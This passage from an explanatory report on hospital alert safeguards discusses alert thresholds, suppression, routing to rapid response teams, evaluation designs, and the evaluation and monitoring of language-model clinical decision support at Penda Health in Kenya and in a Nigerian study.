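| ITE-Transformer (neural network) | 0.924 | 1.5–2.4 |
| Masked CNN (neural network) | 0.961 | 17.6–564 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.899 | 4.1–173 |
| Logistic regression | 0.841 | 6.1–215 |

The model with the highest AUROC was useless at this threshold because it issued alerts for more than 98% of the patients who never developed kidney injury. The ITE-Transformer issued alerts for 7.1% to 7.6% of those patients and detected 72.4% to 99.6% of the injuries, depending on the site.

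Lee and colleagues rightly conclude that choosing a model by discrimination alone would lead to impractical alerts, but much of the difference between models probably comes from using a threshold of 0.5 for all of them. In the standard test, where each model had its own threshold, the Masked CNN had a PPV of 61% at the first hospital, compared with 40% for the ITE-Transformer. A score of 0.5 also did not mean a 50% risk, since recalibration reduced the neural networks' Brier score (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) by 76% to 94%. The sweep therefore partly measured how badly each model needed recalibration.

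The study's NNEs may also be lower than they would be on a real ward. Patients with kidney injury had to have stayed at least 96 hours, but other patients only 24, so the study left out injuries that developed soon after admission.

### Reducing alerts without raising the threshold

Raising the threshold removes the alerts with the lowest scores, whether or not they are useful. Other controls remove alerts for other reasons, and each can hide a case in a different way.

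| Control | Work it saves | How it can hide a case |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress repeats | Second and later alerts for the same patient | The patient gets worse during the quiet period |
| Exclude patients already under treatment | Alerts that call for nothing new | The treatment is for a different problem, or isn't working |
| Use severity tiers | Interruptions about patients at moderate risk | Nobody looks at the middle tier |
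| Display without interrupting | Pop-ups that staff must close | Staff don't open the list |
| Send alerts to a dedicated team | Interruptions for ward staff | The team is busy, or knows the patient less well |
| Retire the alert | All of its alerts | The few patients it helped lose it |

Suppressing repeat alerts can save the most work when a model updates its scores often. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) describes a deterioration tool that updates each patient's risk every 20 minutes and pages staff if it is above a threshold. After each page, the tool sends no more about that patient for six hours. This cuts the number of pages for a patient who stays above the threshold all day from as many as 72 to four. The danger is that a patient could go from worrying to critical two hours after a page without triggering another. A hospital can reduce this risk by allowing a new alert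 within the six hours if the score rises by a set amount.

Suppressing alerts for patients already under treatment can make a safeguard look worse. If Michigan had suppressed the Epic model's alerts for patients with sepsis who had already received timely antibiotics, the PPV would have fallen from 12% to 3%, although no patient would have lost a useful prompt. A hospital that suppresses such alerts should therefore count how many of the remaining alerts require action, as well as how many are correct. It also needs to define treatment narrowly, because a patient taking an antibiotic for a bladder infection can still develop sepsis.

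Tiers let a hospital flag patients at moderate risk without interrupting anyone. In the earlier example, the 663 alerts above the higher threshold could go to a nurse's phone, and the other 512 patients could appear on a list that someone reviews once per shift. The hospital would miss 75 cases if nobody reviewed the list, and about 62 if the review found half of the 25 cases on it.

Tiers can also help a hospital decide where a complex model is worth using. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of about 2.1 million hospital encounters in Denmark. The study compared a machine learning model with the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), the simple points system behind the Duke alert that nurses mostly ignored. The table shows how many more deaths within 24 hours the model correctly identified than NEWS.

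| Patients | Extra correct identifications per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|
| All | 1.9 at most |
| Low risk (NEWS of 0–4) | 0.9 |
| High risk (NEWS of 7 or more) | 78.1 |

Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for high-risk patients. However, the difference in benefit between high-risk and low-risk patients is partly because few low-risk patients die, so no model could identify many more of those deaths. Those deaths may also be the ones clinicians least expect.

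#### Retiring and redesigning alerts at Vanderbilt

Most hospitals add alerts more readily than they remove them. Vanderbilt University Medical Center tried to reverse this with Clickbusters, a programme in which clinicians and informatics staff reviewed existing alerts one by one and decided whether to keep, change or retire them. The hospital's 419 alerts fired about 488,000 times a week, and about 43,000 of those firings interrupted someone's work.

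In two three-month rounds, the participants reviewed 84 alerts and reduced the number of weekly firings by more than 70,000, or 15%. This is a large reduction for a modest effort, and no model needed retraining. But the number of firings measures only the work that alerts create. To show that patients were no worse off, the hospital would also need to know how often clinicians had acted on the alerts it removed, and whether patients still received the recommended care afterwards.

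### Who receives the alert

An alert works only if the person who gets it has the time and authority to act. Large evaluations have tested sending alerts to remote nurses, to the treating clinicians, and to rapid response teams, which are mobile groups that assess patients who may be deteriorating.

Kaiser Permanente, a US health organisation, chose to have remote nurses screen the alerts for its hospitals in Northern California. These specially trained nurses review the records of patients whose scores pass the threshold, and call the hospital's rapid response team if they are concerned. Ward staff don't see the alerts, so they hear only about patients whom a nurse has already checked.

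Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals at different times, so its researchers could compare patients who reached the threshold where the programme was running with those who reached it where the programme had not yet started. In results published in 2020, patients in the first group were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of the alert, after adjustment for differences between the groups (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Kaiser did not randomise the order of the hospitals, but a staggered start gives better evidence than comparing one year with the next, because both groups include patients from the same months.

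TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, goes to the treating clinicians, who confirm that they suspect sepsis or dismiss the alert. In two 2022 studies of five hospitals, it flagged 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. By contrast, nurses ignored 86% of the Duke alerts.

The evidence that TREWS saved lives is weaker. Among patients with sepsis who had not yet received antibiotics, adjusted in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But all of these patients had an alert, so the comparison is only between those whose clinicians responded quickly and those whose clinicians didn't. Clinicians may respond faster when sepsis is obvious or when the ward is quiet, and either could improve survival even if the alert had no effect.

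#### Automatic calls to rapid response teams at 11 hospitals

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sends its most urgent alerts straight to rapid response teams. The alerts are based on the Epic Deterioration Index, which combines vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age into a score from 0 to 100. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15 drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* describes how a committee began testing the tool at the group's main hospital in February 2023, found it oversensitive and adjusted it. The committee settled on green, yellow and red tiers, with red starting at 60. It chose to send red alerts to the rapid response team rather than the bedside nurse to limit administrative work and avoid delays. Each alert appears on the team members' phones with the main reason for the high score.

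The software also suppresses alerts for patients who already receive intensive or comfort care, and for those who have had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours, according to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026).

Thomas Nahass and colleagues evaluated the programme in 23,132 high-risk patients. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the main results:

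| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with a rapid response evaluation | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Deaths in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

After adjustment for differences in risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The lack of a significant increase in transfers doesn't prove that early evaluation prevents unnecessary escalation, although Pennic says it does.

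Comparing two periods leaves several other explanations open. The unadjusted figures correspond to a 24% fall in the odds of death, so adjustment removed about a quarter of the apparent effect. Patients in the later period were evidently at lower risk on recorded factors, and they may also have differed in ways that weren't recorded.

The group also introduced a new sepsis alert and a new process for reviewing deaths, according to *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a summary from AONL, an association of nurse leaders. Either change could have saved lives without the deterioration index.

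The size of the effect also suggests that the extra team visits were not the only cause. For every 1,000 high-risk stays, about 122 more included a team visit, and there were about 33 fewer deaths (an 18% reduction in the odds, starting from a death rate of 23.1%). To account for all of those 33, the extra visits would have had to save more than one in four of the patients who received them. Earlier visits to patients whom the team would have seen anyway could explain some of the difference. According to Rutgers Health, the researchers credit the combination of staff education, greater awareness and the alerts.

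A change in who counts as high-risk could also lower the death rate. Suppose that 1,000 patients reach a score of 60 before the programme and 231 die. Afterwards, nurses record vital signs more often, and 242 milder cases briefly reach 60 as well. If all 242 survive and the other 231 deaths still occur, the death rate falls from 23.1% to 18.6% even though the programme has saved no lives. This example is extreme, but it shows why a hospital should also report deaths among all admissions, whose number doesn't depend on the score. Deaths within 30 days, which Kaiser used, are also a safer measure than deaths in hospital, because a hospital can lower its in-hospital deaths by discharging dying patients to a hospice.

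An older study, *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, also compared two periods, before and after the introduction of automatic calls to a rapid response team. Mortality among patients with notifications fell from 22.0% to 17.3%, almost the same drop as at RWJBarnabas, but with only 304 and 365 patients in the two periods, chance could explain the difference (p = 0.12). The patients had also changed, as the share with an order not to attempt resuscitation before their first notification rose from 12% to 19%.

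#### Comparing patients on either side of the threshold

Patients whose scores peak in the high 50s, just below the red-alert threshold of 60, can serve as a comparison group. They are treated in the same hospitals in the same months as higher-scoring patients, with the same staff training and reviews of deaths, but they never trigger a red alert. If their death rate fell as much as that of patients above 60, the alert was probably not the cause.

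This comparison also has weaknesses. Patients below the threshold are less ill, so other improvements in care may help them less. Staff who have learned to watch the score may treat a patient who scores 58 more actively, which would hide some of the programme's benefit. Treatment also affects the peak score, since a patient who improves at 57 never reaches 60.

A regression discontinuity study compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold, which reduces the difference in illness between the two groups. A patient who scores 66 is hardly more ill than one who scores 64, so a sudden difference in outcomes at 65 probably comes from the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this method at Stanford, where a score of 65 on the same Epic index triggered the alert, according to The Hospitalist. At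 the threshold, alerts reduced the share of patients who needed a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or resuscitation by 10.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be very small or very large.

Rapid response calls counted as a bad outcome at Stanford, where the alert prompted the patient's own nurse and doctor to confer. At RWJBarnabas, the programme was meant to increase these calls. A hospital therefore can't tell from the number of calls alone whether its alerts are working. The Stanford result also applies only to patients with scores near the threshold of 65, so it doesn't show what would happen if the hospital lowered the threshold to 50.

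### Testing a change before adopting it

Before a hospital raises a threshold, it can use its logs to list every patient whose alert would not have fired at the higher threshold. It can then estimate how many of those alerts called for action through a blinded review of a sample, like the one described earlier.

Before a hospital lowers a threshold, it can run the new one in silent mode to see how much work it would add to each shift. Silent mode can't show whether staff would keep up with that work or whether earlier treatment would help.

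Researchers can answer those questions by withholding alerts from some patients. A team at Mount Sinai in New York had the software create alerts in all the units they studied but send them only in some. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports that patients in the units with live alerts were more likely to receive drugs to support the heart and circulation, and less likely to die within 30 days. Because the software scored patients in both groups, the researchers could compare patients who would have triggered the same alert. But they did not assign units at random, so staffing or other differences between units could have contributed to the results.

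Randomising whole units solves that problem. It also suits alerts better than randomising patients, because a nurse who learns from one patient's alert may apply the lesson to the next patient. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial of a warning system that analyses nurses' notes and records. Across 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, in-hospital mortality was 0.55% in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

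Few hospitals could run such a trial alone. Even if patients were randomised individually, detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 7,300 patients in each group. Randomising units takes more because patients on the same unit resemble each other. The effect of a modest change in threshold is even harder to detect, since the patients between the two thresholds in the earlier example include only 25 cases a year. A single hospital can realistically measure how quickly these patients receive treatment, but not whether more of them die. A group of hospitals can do better by introducing the change at different times, in a random order.

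### Which measures to watch together

When a hospital raises a threshold, most of the figures on a typical monitoring dashboard improve automatically. These figures come from the earlier example, with 10,000 admissions a year and clinicians who judge every alert correctly:

| Measure | Before | After | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day | 3.2 | 1.8 | Better |
| PPV | 17.0% | 26.4% | Better |
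| Override rate | 83% | 74% | Better |
| Missed cases per year | 50 | 75 | Worse |

Only the last row shows the harm, and it is the only one that requires information about patients without alerts. A hospital that tracks just the other three could raise its threshold every year and record an improvement each time.

The extra missed cases are easier to find than missed cases in general because all of them have scores between the old and new thresholds. If clinicians review a random 100 of the 512 patients in that range, they should find about five cases. That gives an estimate of 25 for the year, with a standard error of about 10. Reviewing all 512 would take as long as the evaluations the change was meant to avoid.

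The hospital should also track how soon patients with the event receive treatment, whether or not they had an alert, along with unplanned transfers to intensive care and deaths among all admissions. For a sepsis alert, it should also track antibiotic use in patients without an infection, since false alerts can lead to unnecessary treatment as well as extra work for staff. Before the change, clinicians can agree on when they would reverse it, such as if there is more than one additional missed case for every 20 evaluations avoided.

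## Safeguards built on language models

A safeguard built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that answers in ordinary words, reads a clinician's notes and writes a warning if something seems wrong or missing. It can catch kinds of error for which nobody has written a rule or trained a risk model, but it is harder to adjust and monitor. Before a hospital raises the threshold of a sepsis alert, for example, it can list every patient who would lose an alert, but it can't do this with a safeguard built on a language model.

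### What changes when a language model writes the warnings

A risk model gives each patient a probability, which analysts can compare with outcomes and correct with an intercept and a slope. A language model safeguard usually gives a severity level, such as red, and a written explanation, so there is no probability to recalibrate. The closest equivalent to a calibration check is to have experts count, for each severity level, how often the clinician had made an error.

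Developers define each severity level in the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with the patient's notes, and usually include a few examples. Rewording a definition serves the same purpose as moving a threshold, but nobody can calculate the effect in advance, and a change meant to reduce one kind of warning may also affect others.

Written advice can also contain errors that a risk score can't. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) give examples from clinics in Kenya. The model read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

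Most hospitals use a commercial language model over the internet, and the vendor can update or withdraw it without any decision by the hospital. A new release may give better advice and still issue far more red alerts, because developers tuned the prompt to the previous release.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

The tool in those examples is AI Consult, which checks for errors at Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern for one. AI Consult sends the officers' notes, without patients' names or other identifiers, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

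In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that its use grew from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians often skipped it when a case seemed familiar. A safeguard that works only on request can't help a clinician who is confident but wrong, so the paper recommended looking for alternatives.

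Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians used this version. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and the final records reflected it at least partly in 67 of them. The advice reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 visits, but such a risk remained in 548. Clinicians thus seemed more likely to follow bad advice than to benefit from good advice. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because 37 of the harmful responses omitted an important possible diagnosis, and a clinician who ignored such a response but missed the same diagnosis could appear to have followed it. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

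#### Redesigning the alerts

In January 2025, Penda launched a second version that runs automatically rather than on request. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Whenever a clinician finishes a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves to another field, the software sends everything written so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a safety-critical concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can leave the decision unchanged.

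Penda had first considered checking the notes only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Checking earlier caused a different problem in testing. If a red alert about one part of the record appeared while the clinician was typing in the next, acknowledging the alert triggered a check of the unfinished text, which could produce another red alert, and so on. The engineers ended the loop by stopping acknowledgements from triggering checks. Testing only the model's answers would not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in the software around the model.

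Early prompts also produced too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories. The omissions were real, but acting on every alert would have required far longer histories than Penda's clinicians normally record. Penda therefore chose a more lenient threshold for history, which left some real gaps unflagged. Missing vital signs could still trigger a red alert, because clinicians need vital signs to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Penda set both rules through the wording and examples in the prompt. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that after launch, Penda also dealt with alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which its clinics don't routinely take.

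Penda staff discovered the delays only when they watched clinicians at work. The model was now receiving so many requests at once that its advice arrived too late to use. Engineers rewrote the software and brought the average response time below three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. Faster software could not fix this, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

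#### The "left in red" rate

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. It ran in silent mode for the other half, so Penda could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The study covered almost 40,000 visits.

Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response about at least one part of the record was red. If a clinician corrects the problem, the next check will probably return yellow or green. A high rate can mean clinicians don't see the alerts, don't read them or disagree with them.

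In the first month, clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer visits in red than the controls did. Penda reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally sound, and began active coaching in March. Respected colleagues at each clinic discussed cases where an alert had helped. Penda also told each clinician how often they left visits in red and how that compared with their peers, which surprised many of them.

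| | With alerts, start | With alerts, end | Silent mode, start | Silent mode, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red | 35–40% | 20% | 35–40% | 40% |
| Visits that started red | 45% | 35% | 45–50% | 45–50% |

Neither rate fell among the silent controls, so changes to the prompt probably don't explain the fall in these figures. Penda was still revising the prompt in February, but a more lenient prompt would have lowered both rates for the controls too, even with no change in clinicians' behaviour.

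Coaching did not work for every clinician. The clinician at the 10th percentile went from leaving 20% of visits in red to none, but at the 90th percentile, among the least responsive clinicians, the rate rose again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians may have been generally disengaged.

A visit "started red" if the model's first response about any part of the record was red. The fall from 45% to 35% suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some problems before an alert appeared. It could also mean that they had learned which wording avoided a red response. The study did not test whether the improvement would last if the alerts were switched off again.

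#### Better care or better notes?

To measure the quality of care, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could be due to chance. Coaching probably explains much of the improvement, but the tool had also become faster and better tuned by March.

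The physicians saw only the written record. If a clinician asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer, an alert can improve the record without changing the care. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The left-in-red rate had also fallen to half the controls' rate, while treatment errors were only 13% lower. The comparison is rough because the left-in-red rate covers every part of the record, but it suggests clinicians improved more on the tool's measure than on the physicians'.

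The tool also lengthened visits, from a median of 13.0 minutes without it to 16.4 with it. Clinicians using it avoided about one treatment error for every 14 visits, or very roughly one per 48 extra minutes, though they also avoided other kinds of error in that time.

Patients reported no clear benefit from the tool. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with it and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no recorded answer. Patient reports can also make poor care look good. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

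Penda's safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but they show that silent mode can withhold warnings about patients who later die. A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after seeing a clinician in the control group, where the tool's alerts were logged but not shown. The log contained several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool raised red alerts, which were not yet reliably visible on clinicians' screens.

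OpenAI, which sells the model, funded the study, helped analyze and report the results, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these interests could have influenced the results, but an independently analyzed trial that measures patient outcomes was still needed.

### The 2026 randomised trial

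*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports such a trial at Penda's 16 clinics. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

The trial randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Staff who did not know which group patients were in phoned them on days 3 and 14, and physicians judged the reported events.

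| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,654 | 4,693 |
| Treatment failures | 94 (2.0%) | 102 (2.2%) |

The trial found no significant change in treatment failure (odds ratio 0.77 after adjustment for clinic and clinician, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the records preferred the decisions made with the tool. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the trial found no clear improvement in specific areas of care, such as antibiotics for fever, malaria drugs, high blood pressure or malnutrition in children. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 cost of running the model.

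The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians can ignore. They found an estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so a modest benefit remains possible. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

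The trial also added no incentives to use the tool. In the earlier rollout, red alerts had changed little before coaching began, so the trial's results may reflect the effect of the software alone more than its effect with coaching. The trial began four days after the rollout ended, so some clinicians in the control group may have recently used the tool. Anything they had learned from it would make the groups more alike.

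#### Why the crude and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The crude failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the odds ratio of 0.77 means the odds of failure were 23% lower. The two results probably differ because patients in the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. The trial randomised clinicians, who saw different numbers of patients in different places. The Zimmerman clinic had 23% of the patients treated with the tool but only 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic had 2% and 13%, respectively.

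This invented example shows how such an imbalance can reverse a result:

| Treatment failures | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 75 of 4,000 (1.88%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the total is higher with the tool because half of the patients seen with it attend the clinic where failure is more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An analysis that adjusts for each clinic's usual failure rate shows the benefit. A few clinicians with many patients and unusually high failure rates could distort the unadjusted comparison in the same way.

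The adjusted result is the better estimate, but it is imprecise because only 196 treatment failures occurred in the whole trial. NPR described it as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, without mentioning that the crude rate was higher with the tool. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but some of this agreement comes from the statistical method, which pulls the estimate for a clinic with few failures towards the overall average.

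#### What clinicians did with red alerts

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the model's responses that came with a red alert. They rated 91.8% as at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

These ratings don't measure the alerts' PPV, because advice can be safe and appropriate without pointing out a real error. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and rarely wrong. The review also included only red alerts, so it can't show how many errors the model missed.

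The reviewing physicians considered the clinicians' responses justified in 28.4% of cases. They must have rejected at least half of the responses that followed the advice partially, even if they rejected all the others. The clinicians may have dismissed a lot of good advice, although they had seen the patient and the reviewers had only the record.

### A Nigerian study with doctors who saw the patients

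Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested whether this difference matters. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual care. Afterwards the physician compared the health worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which. (A software error meant that physicians saw the original plan first in the early weeks, so the researchers excluded those weeks from these ratings.)

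The health workers said the advice helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, and they changed their prescriptions for 54%. The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the advice reduced that share by only 0.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. With the advice, fewer plans left out a needed medicine, but more included a useless test.

Academic physicians also used the written records to judge the plans for 59 of these patients. The researchers chose patients whose original plans looked especially harmful or whose ratings had changed a lot, so the figures don't represent patients in general.

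| The same 59 patients | Original plans with an error | Change after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who examined the patient | 93% | −3.6 points (not significant) |
| Physicians who read the record | 63% | −15.8 points (significant) |

Much of the disagreement between the examining physicians and the academic reviewers concerned uncontrolled high blood pressure, which the advice led health workers to treat more actively. Either group may have been right. The reviewers may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep taking the drugs.

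Laboratory tests gave a more objective check, but they covered only three conditions. The advice led health workers to drop 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. It also led them to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and each set of tests found one new case. Broader testing of patients with symptoms found anaemia in about 11%, so the model seems to have been poor at choosing whom to test for anaemia, although with only 27 tests this could be chance.

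Human review did little to separate good advice from bad. The researchers had another model, GPT-5, compare each recommendation with the examining physician's plan. Health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. This may reflect automation bias or a lack of the knowledge needed to tell the two apart. When the researchers gave the model the physician's observations instead of the incomplete notes, its advice about tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

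The Nigerian results don't refute the Kenyan ones, because the studies differed in several ways. The Nigerian health workers had less training than Penda's clinical officers and knew that their plans would not affect treatment. They received about four recommendations per patient, without Penda's coloured alerts or coaching. But all the ratings of clinical decisions in the Kenyan studies came from people who read records, and in Nigeria that method produced much more favourable results. The Kenyan ratings therefore probably overstate the improvement in care, though nobody knows by how much.

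### Monitoring a language model safeguard

A hospital can monitor a safeguard built on a language model with a combination of fixed test cases, expert review, automatic grading and logs, because each can detect problems that the others miss.

#### Rerunning fixed test cases

During the rollout, Penda used the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, according to OpenAI. Agweyu and colleagues list a May 2025 release for the trial, but the trial enrolled its first patients in April, so either an earlier release was used for those patients or the stated date is imprecise. The effect of the new release can't be determined by comparing the two studies, because they also differed in coaching and design, and measuring it would require running both releases on the same cases.

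Suppose a hospital keeps 300 past visits, and experts agree that 100 of them contain a serious error. It runs the old and new releases with the same prompt:

| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Red alerts for visits with a serious error | 80 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| Red alerts for other visits | 20 of 200 | 10 of 200 |

The new release halves the false alerts but misses six more errors. To judge whether chance could explain these differences, the hospital looks only at visits where the releases disagree. Suppose that among visits with errors, the old release alone flagged ten and the new one alone flagged four. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Suppose also that among visits without errors, the old release alone flagged 13 and the new one alone flagged three, a split that would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The hospital can then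 be fairly confident that the new release saves work, but less sure that it catches fewer errors. If there were twice as many visits with errors and the results split in the same proportions, the drop in caught errors would also be statistically significant.

The hospital should run each test case several times, because language models choose their words partly at random. Developers control the amount of randomness with a setting called temperature. The trial used a low value, 0.1, which reduces the variation but may not remove it, so the same notes could be rated yellow one time and red the next. Test cases should include past failures, such as the misread abbreviation, and should not appear as examples in the prompt. The hospital also needs to measure response time. Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because late advice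 was of little use to clinicians.

#### Expert review of a sample

Fixed cases don't show how the tool performs on today's patients, so clinicians also need to review a random sample of recent responses. The result depends heavily on who reviews them and what they count as harmful. In an audit of the first version, Penda's own quality team found no unsafe advice in 100 cases, while the later review found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of responses. If both had applied the same standard to similar cases, the chance of finding none in 100 would have been less than 1 in 3,000. If Penda's team had counted only what the later reviewers called major concerns (2.5% of responses), the chance would have been about 8%. A hospital therefore needs a written definition of harm, with examples, before it can compare one year's review with the next.

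The sample should include yellow and green responses as well as red ones. Korom and colleagues compared the final colour for each part of the record with the physicians' ratings:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnosis error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with a test-ordering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colours clearly ranked visits by risk for diagnosis and treatment but were almost uninformative for test ordering, so Penda could reconsider those alerts or rewrite that part of the prompt. Physicians still found a treatment error in a third of visits with a green tick. Some of these apparent errors reflect disagreement between physicians, who agreed only moderately better than chance on whether a visit contained an error.

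#### Checking automatic graders

A language model can grade every visit at little cost, but first the hospital must check its grades against clinicians'. The AI Consult study compared two OpenAI models with its physicians. This table shows how much the tool reduced errors according to each of them:

| Type of error | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
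| Tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

GPT-4.1 and o3 agreed with physicians more often than physicians agreed with each other. For history, GPT-4.1 came within one point of a physician's rating on a five-point scale 87% of the time, while two physicians came within one point of each other 78% of the time. But this is a weak test, because a grader that gave every visit a 3 would be within one point of every rating except 1 and 5. After allowing for chance, the models agreed with physicians only slightly more than physicians agreed with each other about whether a history contained an error.

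Despite high agreement with the physicians, the models' ratings also showed a larger benefit from the tool than the physicians' ratings did, especially for history and treatment. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because clinicians with AI Consult had revised their notes in response to one OpenAI model, and other OpenAI models may favour the same features. A hospital can test for this by comparing the grader's ratings with clinicians' ratings separately for notes written with and without the tool.

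In Nigeria, GPT-5 and the examining physicians both found a small, non-significant reduction in harm, but GPT-5 found harm in far more plans overall. A hospital that replaces its grader could therefore see its measured error rate jump even though care has not changed. It should keep the grader's version fixed, or regrade a set of old visits whenever the version changes.

#### Logging alert severity

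Sudden changes show up fastest in logs. Besides the model version, each log entry should include the prompt version, the colour of the response, the response time, whether the clinician saw the response, and what the clinician then changed. If red alerts become more common everywhere on the day of an update, the update is the likely cause. If they increase at only one clinic, staff or equipment there may have changed. Penda's system made over 8,000 model calls a day, so even one extra red response per 100 calls would mean about 80 more pop-ups a day if every clinician had the tool. Logs can also be used to find mistakes in the settings, such as one during the trial that briefly gave some control clinicians access to AI Consult.

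Clinicians' own feedback is a poor substitute for these checks. Obong'o and colleagues report that 99.5% of clinicians' ratings of the first version were positive, even though physicians found harmful advice in it. Clinicians rated only 31% of responses.

If a hospital changes the prompt and has no silent controls, it can run the old and new prompts on the same stored visits to measure how much of any fall in the left-in-red rate comes from the new wording.

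## Who monitors, who acts and what regulators require

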